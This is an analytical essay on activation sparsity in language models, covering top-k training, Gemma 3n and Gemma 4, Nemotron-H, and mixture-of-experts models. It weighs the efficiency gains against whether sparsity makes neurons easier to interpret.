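The study has more serious weaknesses than its sample of 100 neurons, since the intervals are much narrower than the gap between 0.667 and 0.866. All 35 models used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs. Children's stories are also unusually simple. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons specialise in word patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and that a model this small cannot represent abstract reasoning or knowledge about the world. Features for such reasoning and knowledge may be harder to assign to single neurons.

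The largest gap is in sparsity. The Sparse Transformer keeps 0.1% of its neurons active, while most methods for faster inference keep 5% to 50% active. Only the models from Sakana AI and Nvidia come close, at 0.5%. AutoInterp scores exist for k = 8 and for no limit, but not for any value in between, so it is unclear whether the benefit appears gradually or only at extreme sparsity.

All 35 models are public, so other researchers could easily test whether moderate sparsity improves interpretability without extra neurons. They could compare the interpretability scores of the dense model with 256 neurons per layer to those of the sparse models of the same width with k = 16, 32 and 64. These sparse models have 6%, 12.5% and 25% of their neurons active, close to the levels in Spark Transformer and many relufied models.

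### TopK Language Models: a mask on the vector between blocks

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) also built top-k into training for interpretability, but they applied it to the vector that passes from one transformer block to the next, keeping its 64 largest entries out of 1,024 or 2,048. They call the vector's entries neurons, but these are not MLP neurons, and the MLP layers have no top-k limit. The last two blocks stay dense, and the top-k mask takes effect gradually over the first 20% of training.

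The largest model has 24 layers, 2,048 entries and about a billion parameters. The team trained it and a dense version on about 20 billion tokens.

| Test | Dense | Top-k | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 9.33 | 11.63 | – |
| ARC-Easy | 64.1% | 32.6% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.5% | 21.4% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |
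| Winogrande | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |
| LAMBADA | 38.8% | 35.1% | – |

The top-k model lost half of its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as "just a few points", which is true of LAMBADA and of the tests on which the dense model was close to guessing. A dense model with eight layers had a lower perplexity (11.22) than the 24-layer top-k model.

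Making the vector wider improved perplexity more than accuracy. An eight-layer top-k model with 8,192 entries reached a perplexity of 10.28, compared with 14.67 for a dense model with 1,024 entries. But it scored 39.1% on ARC-Easy, lower than the dense model's 50.0%.

Instead of AutoInterp, Takahashi and colleagues used other measures, including token entropy, which is low if an entry responds mainly to a few words of the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 in the top-k models and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the dense ones. If the entropies use natural logarithms, 6 to 7 is equivalent to responding equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens. That is more selective than the dense models, but far from a single meaning. Applying a mask to a trained dense model would probably lower token entropy too, by removing weak responses, so the result doesn't show how much the top-k models' training contributed.

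Their other measure, semantic entropy, reflects how varied the similarities are between the tokens that activate an entry most strongly. It was 3.0 to 3.7 with top-k and 4.3 to 4.4 without. A low score doesn't establish that the tokens share a meaning, because tokens that are all equally unrelated would also have uniform similarities and score low.

The team also chose some entries with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand and increased their values while the model continued "Once upon a time". Raising an entry labelled "work" produced text about a power plant and a challenging project, and raising one labelled "number" produced a nonsensical string of number words. These entries clearly affect the output, but the examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such entries are. The team also didn't run a matching test on the dense model.

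### Ordinary neurons may already give small circuits

The case for added sparsity depends partly on the belief that the neurons of ordinary, dense models are a poor unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model. They looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, for example by choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They compared neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be more interpretable.

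Earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons had to be much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues argue that those studies measured the wrong thing, the entries of the MLP's output vector y. Each entry of y is a sum over all the neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything by itself. The activations hᵢ are a more natural choice because each belongs to a single neuron. Switching from y to h made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

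A better estimate of each neuron's effect on the output closed the remaining gap. Circuits of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, were then almost perfectly faithful and complete, and as compact as circuits from sparse autoencoders. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

This count of 200 neurons is not comparable with the Sparse Transformer's 12. Arora and colleagues set the neurons outside the circuit to their average values instead of zero, which disturbs the model less. They also used a much larger model and measured only its choice between two verb forms.

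They then traced how the model answers a two-step question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model output the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

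A neuron can be useful in a circuit without being monosemantic. One of the neurons that help produce "Austin" responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

If ordinary neurons in large models are already this useful, the gain from added sparsity may be smaller than the results for the Sparse Transformer suggest. Its dense baselines scored barely above chance and may be a poor guide to the neurons of a large model. But matching sparse autoencoders may not be a high standard, so neurons could do so and still have plenty of room for improvement. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a Sparse Transformer layer, where the true units are known. The vectors it learned had an average cosine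 similarity of only 0.47 with the real neurons' output vectors. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which developers made sparse for efficiency, offer some evidence about whether sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) shows that an MoE layer is mathematically equivalent to one wide MLP in which the unused experts' neurons are all zero.

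*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in MoE models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, and proposes treating a whole expert as the unit to interpret. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reached a similar result with k-sparse probing. This method picks the k neurons whose activity differs most between tokens with and without a concept, then trains a simple classifier on them alone. The classifiers did better on MoE models than on dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and the gap was still wide with only one neuron.

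Such a result shows that a neuron detects a concept well, but the same neuron may also respond to other concepts. Korznikov and colleagues cite research in which the active units of MoE models remain polysemantic. Both findings can be true if those units are still polysemantic, but less so than the units of dense models. An MoE model also has many more neurons than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. This fits Elhage and colleagues' argument that features can separate when extra neurons add little computation, but it also means the MoE results are weak evidence about methods that keep the width fixed.

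### A test that Gemma 3n makes possible

As of early October 2026, there were no known interpretability tests of a relufied model, Spark Transformer, Gemma 3n or the Sakana AI models. The closest evidence comes from OPT, where Voita and colleagues found that many of the live neurons in the sparse early layers detect particular tokens or short token sequences. Larger OPT models have more of these token detectors. Some other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, largely regardless of the words. These neurons are specific, but detecting a token is simple, and neurons in the early layers of dense models might do it too.

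Gemma 3n would suit a direct test because only its first ten layers are sparse. All layers in the E4B version have the same width, so comparing the sparse layers with the dense ones would test sparsity without extra neurons, which is the setup in most efficiency work.

Simply comparing the first ten layers with the other 25 would confuse sparsity with depth. *CE-Bench* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders at six depths in Gemma-2-2B and found that those in the middle layers were the most interpretable. A dense model such as Gemma 3 4B can serve as a control:

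effect of sparsity = (early − late in Gemma 3n) − (early − late in Gemma 3 4B)

If the early layers of Gemma 3n scored 0.75 and the late ones 0.65, while layers at the same relative depths in Gemma 3 4B scored 0.68 and 0.65, the estimated effect would be 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. With 100 neurons, the intervals in the Sparse Transformer study were about ±0.05. The Gemma comparison combines four averages, which doubles the uncertainty, so it would need about 400 neurons per group to be as precise.

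The comparison should also use the same definition of "active" for sparse and dense layers. The dense layers use GELU, so nearly every neuron has a non-zero value for every token, and there are no texts with the neuron inactive to test against. When choosing texts for the dense layers, researchers could count only the top 5% of activations as active, without changing how the model runs. Otherwise the sparse layers might score higher just because the mask sets their weak activations to zero.

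One could then score the neurons with AutoInterp and with the intruder test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which needs no written descriptions. In this test, a language model is given five texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the unit. The other four all come from the same tenth of the activation range, so the test also shows whether weak activations make sense. For comparison, Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for all Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

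Gemma 3n differs from Gemma 3 in other ways, including its per-layer embeddings, so it would be especially useful to compare layers 10 and 11 within Gemma 3n. Sparsity falls from 95% to zero between them, while depth hardly changes. If scores dropped suddenly there, with no similar drop in Gemma 3 4B, that would be good evidence that sparsity makes neurons more specific. To see whether sparsity also makes circuits smaller, researchers could run the subject-verb test on both models and count how many early-layer neurons each needs.

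## Whether frontier developers will adopt activation sparsity

Gemma 3n may be the only Gemma model on which researchers can run that test, because Google dropped the sparse layers in its successor, Gemma 4. In Google's library, the page for *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* lists 95% sparsity for the first ten layers. Gemma 4, a family of open models from 2026, includes new E2B and E4B versions for phones and laptops. In its Transformers library, Hugging Face (2026) builds Gemma 4's text MLP from the MLP of Gemma 3, a dense model, and changes only the width. The same file reuses other parts of Gemma 3n, such as its normalization layers, but not its MLP.

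The Gemma 4 code comes from Hugging Face, not Google, but it has to run the weights that Google trained. If Google had trained some layers with 95% of their activations masked, running them without the mask would give different outputs.

Google has published little about the change. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) notes that E2B and E4B keep Gemma 3n's per-layer embeddings, but does not mention activation sparsity in the MLPs. Hugging Face's *Welcome Gemma 4* comes closest to explaining why it was dropped, saying that the new models leave out "complex or inconclusive features such as Altup" in a design meant to work across many software libraries. AltUp, another Gemma 3n feature, widens each token's vector without widening every layer's computation to match. This remark is only a hint, because it doesn't mention activation sparsity and comes from Hugging Face rather than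 Google.

The speedup may have been too small to be worthwhile. Ten of Gemma 3n's 35 layers were sparse, so even ideal code would have made the model only about 1.14 times as fast, and llama.cpp never used the zeros. Sparsity could also have hurt quality, but this can't be checked because, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the public release has no experiments that separate the effects of individual design choices.

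### What Google used instead

Gemma 4's small models rely mainly on quantization and speculative decoding for speed. Google DeepMind trained versions to work with 2-bit or 4-bit weights, which shrinks E4B's weights from 9.0 to 2.3 gigabytes and E2B's from 4.6 to 0.8. Single-user decoding spends most of its time reading weights, so quantization could make E4B up to 3.9 times as fast as the 16-bit version, a much larger gain than Gemma 3n's sparse layers could provide.

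Each model also comes with a small drafter for speculative decoding. Speculative decoding makes activation sparsity less useful because the model checks several drafted tokens at once, so it processes a batch even with one user. If four tokens each activated 5% of the neurons independently, the largest possible speedup for a gated MLP would fall from 2.7x to 2.2x. The drop would be somewhat smaller if the tokens tended to activate the same neurons.

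The drafters for E2B and E4B do use a form of top-k. Scoring all 262,000 vocabulary entries would take most of a drafter's computation, so the drafter first picks the most promising clusters of tokens and scores only 4,096 entries. This suits the hardware better than skipping scattered neurons, because each cluster can be one block of weights. It is also safer, because if the drafter misses the right token, the main model corrects the mistake and only a little time is lost.

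### Nemotron-H: sparse without a sparsity target

Models can also develop high sparsity when their developers don't aim for it. Nemotron-H-8B, an open Nvidia model, combines attention and MLP layers with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention whose computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. Its MLPs use squared ReLU. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured an average sparsity of 92.7% over 256 batches of text, and no batch averaged below 91.8%. They also found that sparsity rose from about 50% to 82% during the training of Modded-NanoGPT, a much smaller model with squared ReLU.

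It is unclear whether Nvidia chose squared ReLU for its sparsity. Zhu and colleagues describe the function as competitive in efficiency and cite Nemotron papers from 2024 and 2025 as examples of its use. Nvidia therefore kept it for more than one model, but this doesn't show why, or whether its newest models still use it. If the reason was quality or training cost, the sparsity is a by-product, and Nvidia could lose it by switching to a better activation function. Developers lost sparsity in a similar way when they moved from ReLU to SiLU and GELU.

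Nemotron-H could still benefit at inference. Because its MLPs are plain, they could run up to 1.86 times as fast for a single user at 92.7% sparsity, without a predictor. But in a batch of 32 independent tokens, the GPU would need about 91% of the neurons.

Zhu and colleagues' compressed storage for training avoids the batch problem, because it skips no weights. With 16-bit numbers, the compressed activations take up roughly this share of the original space:

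(1 − s) + 1/16

The 1/16 accounts for the bits that mark which activations are zero. The result is 13.6% at 92.7% sparsity and would be 7.3% at 99%. A training team therefore has a reason to keep a ReLU-like function even if it never plans to skip neurons, but little reason to push sparsity much beyond what the function gives.

### Phones and laptops as the likeliest place for adoption

The case for adoption is strongest on phones and laptops. They usually serve one user at a time, so the combined set of neurons active across a batch stays small. They also have too little memory for a large mixture of experts (MoE). With 4-bit weights, Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter MoE takes 16.2 gigabytes, although it uses only 2.8 gigabytes for any one token. The dense E4B takes 2.3 gigabytes in total. Activation sparsity would let a dense model read fewer weights without adding any to store, and Meta's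 tests of model casting showed that it can be combined with quantization.

Several large companies are still investing in the research. Staff at Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have published methods, and model casting was published as recently as September 2026. But publishing a method is weak evidence that a company will adopt it. Google used part of the Spark Transformer design in one model family and then left it out of the next.

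The engineering work is a serious obstacle even on small devices. A sparse model needs special code for every kind of chip, and someone has to maintain that code as models change. Google DeepMind chose Gemma 4's weight formats partly because popular inference programs such as llama.cpp already support them. Most users don't benefit from an optimization that those programs don't support.

ReLU may also reduce model quality, although the Apple and Spark Transformer studies differ on how much. Google appears to have stayed with GELU. Meta's documentation for its fairseq2 library lists GELU for every Gemma 4 model, but its layer counts differ from Google's, so it is only supporting evidence.

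Privacy could also be a reason not to use sparsity in hosted services. Jo, Park and colleagues found in *SparSEEty* (2026) that servers that skip inactive neurons can leak their users' text.

### Mixture of experts as a rival

Developers of large models already have a popular way to use only part of a model for each token, called mixture-of-experts (MoE). In the technical report, Google DeepMind lists 13 open-weight entries from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. As of June 19, 2026, 11 of the 13 were MoE models, and the other two, both from Google, were dense. The table shows some of the 13 models.

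| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | MoE | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | MoE | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | MoE | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MoE | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 31 billion | 31 billion | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | MoE | 26 billion | 4 billion | 15% |

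Gemma 4's MoE illustrates why MoE sparsity is hard to beat. According to its model card, each MoE layer has 128 experts, of which a token uses eight, plus a shared expert that every token uses. Eight of 128 is 6%, close to the share of neurons that Nemotron-H or Spark Transformer activates. But a standard gated MLP at 90% sparsity still uses 40% of its weights, because it computes the full gate to choose its active neurons. An MoE layer computes only 128 router scores, then reads each chosen expert whole, as a large block of memory. For each token, the complete model uses 2.8 billion of the 24.5 billion weights in its matrices, or 11%.

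MoE models also face the union problem. If 32 tokens each choose eight of 128 experts independently, together they need about 87% of the experts. But each expert is a dense MLP, so the GPU can process all of that expert's tokens on its fast matrix units, and each token still needs only a few experts' worth of multiplications. The GPU can't use those units when it skips scattered neurons.

The MoE's drawbacks are its memory use and some loss of quality. Raschka notes that all the experts have to be in memory, even though each token uses few of them. He describes the MoE's scores as only moderately below those of the dense 31B model on several tests, such as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the MoE scored 82.6% and the dense model 85.2%. The gap was wider on a test of retrieval from long texts, where they scored 44.1% and 66.4%, and on a set of hard tasks in a computer terminal, where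 they scored 14% and 36%. Still, the MoE uses about a tenth as many matrix weights per token as the dense model.

A developer can also skip neurons inside the experts, but in Park and colleagues' tests this made complete models at most 1.2 times as fast. This speedup may be too small to justify the extra code.

### What closed developers disclose

Outsiders can't know whether the leading closed models have sparse MLPs, because the developers disclose too little. In the Arena table, Google DeepMind gives the type and size of every open model but leaves both blank for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top-ranked model at the time. Closed developers rarely publish the activation function of their main models, which is a finer detail than whether a model is dense or an MoE.

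Gemini Nano is a partial exception, since Google has said that it shares Gemma 3n's architecture.

A closed developer could already be using squared ReLU or top-k masking, or could have tried them and found that they did not help. Published research overrepresents methods that worked well enough to write up, and it comes mostly from models far smaller than the ones these companies sell. Any forecast about the largest models has to be based on developers' incentives and on evidence from open models.

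### From cheaper inference to interpretable neurons

Developers who adopt activation sparsity only to make inference cheaper might, in theory, also get models that are easier to interpret. Five conditions must all hold for this to happen in frontier models.

| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers adopt activation sparsity | Contested | Google shipped it in Gemma 3n and dropped it in Gemma 4. Nvidia used squared ReLU in several models, perhaps for other reasons. |
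| They use it in their largest models | Untested | Closed developers do not disclose it, and most leading open models rely on experts. |
| They train models to be sparse instead of thresholding them afterwards | Supported | Training preserves more quality at high sparsity, and both Gemma 3n and Nemotron-H were sparse from pretraining. |
| So few neurons are active that each one's meaning changes | Untested | AutoInterp scores exist for 0.1% of neurons active and for dense models, with nothing in between. |
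| The sparsity survives changes in hardware | Contested | Speedups vary widely between chips, and developers have abandoned sparse activation functions before. |

The five conditions can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding given that the previous ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for use in the largest models.

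The best-supported condition is that developers will train their models to be sparse. Thresholding leaves neurons' meanings mixed, and in most models it fails well before 90% sparsity. A company that wants more sparsity than that has to train for it, and frontier developers, unlike people who download open models, control their own training. Training for sparsity is therefore the better choice for both speed and interpretability.

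The effect of future hardware on adoption is harder to predict. The Sakana AI and Nvidia code is faster than dense code only when about 98% or more of the neurons are inactive. That threshold depends on how fast an H100 does dense multiplication compared with scattered reads. A chip with faster matrix units would raise the required sparsity, and one with more memory bandwidth would make skipping weights less valuable. Chips that process only non-zero signals, like the ones Richter and colleagues target, would make sparsity more useful. A trained sparse model stays sparse on a new chip, but its successor might be dense. Google switched from sparse to dense layers in one generation, and any interpretability method that relied on the sparse layers would have stopped working for the new models.

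A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Many large models already use MoE, and some studies suggest that neurons in MoE models are less polysemantic than those in dense models. If so, the push for efficiency has already made models somewhat more interpretable, though through experts instead of top-k masking. It is still unclear whether the largest MoE models are also less polysemantic.

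### Where the two aims part

GPUs read memory in blocks, so inference is much faster when neurons are also activated in blocks. This greatly restricts which neurons can be active together. Suppose a layer has 8,000 neurons and each token activates 800. If the layer can select each neuron separately, the number of possible selections has more than a thousand digits. If it instead selects 8 of 80 blocks of 100 neurons, there are only 29 billion. Every neuron in a block is then on for the same tokens, so knowing when a neuron is on doesn't distinguish it from the other 99 in its block. Researchers could try to interpret the blocks instead, as some already propose for the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

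Systems like PowerInfer also run faster when a few frequently active ("hot") neurons account for most activations. In OPT-30B, the hot neurons were active for about one token in seven on average, and a neuron that active is unlikely to represent anything very specific. Periodic top-k shares one set of neurons across a batch, which also favours neurons that are useful for many requests over neurons that respond to something rare.

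How sparse developers would make their models for speed alone depends on the batch size. The table gives the largest possible reduction in weight reads for a standard gated MLP, assuming requests activate neurons independently.

| Neurons active per token | 1 request | 32 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50x | 1.00x |
| 10% | 2.50x | 1.02x |
| 1% | 2.94x | 1.94x |
| 0.1% | 2.99x | 2.82x |

A model serving a single user gains little from having fewer than 10% of its neurons active, so a phone developer would probably stop there. A server handling 32 requests at once gains almost nothing until far fewer are active. This difference is the best argument that pursuing efficiency could lead developers to the sparsity levels at which interpretability has improved. Sakana AI and Nvidia used similar reasoning for their models, which serve large batches with 0.5% of neurons active. But those models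 lost some quality for a speedup of about a fifth, and a server operator can usually gain more from an MoE.

Making layers wider also conflicts with developers' aim of saving computation. Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. If a standard gated MLP were made eight times as wide, the gate alone would require 2.7 times as much computation as the entire original layer, even if every neuron were inactive.

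A gate that needs less computation could change that. With Meta's low-parameter gate, the wider layer's gate would need about as much arithmetic as the original gate did. If only 0.1% of neurons were active, the whole layer would need about a third of the original MLP's arithmetic. It would also have almost six times as many weights to store, which rules out phones but perhaps not data centres. Lomeli and colleagues tested the gate mainly at about 90% sparsity, and it might not be precise enough to pick out a few rare, specific neurons. Testing this gate in a small model with MLPs eight times the usual width and 0.1% to 1% of neurons active would show whether one design can serve both aims.
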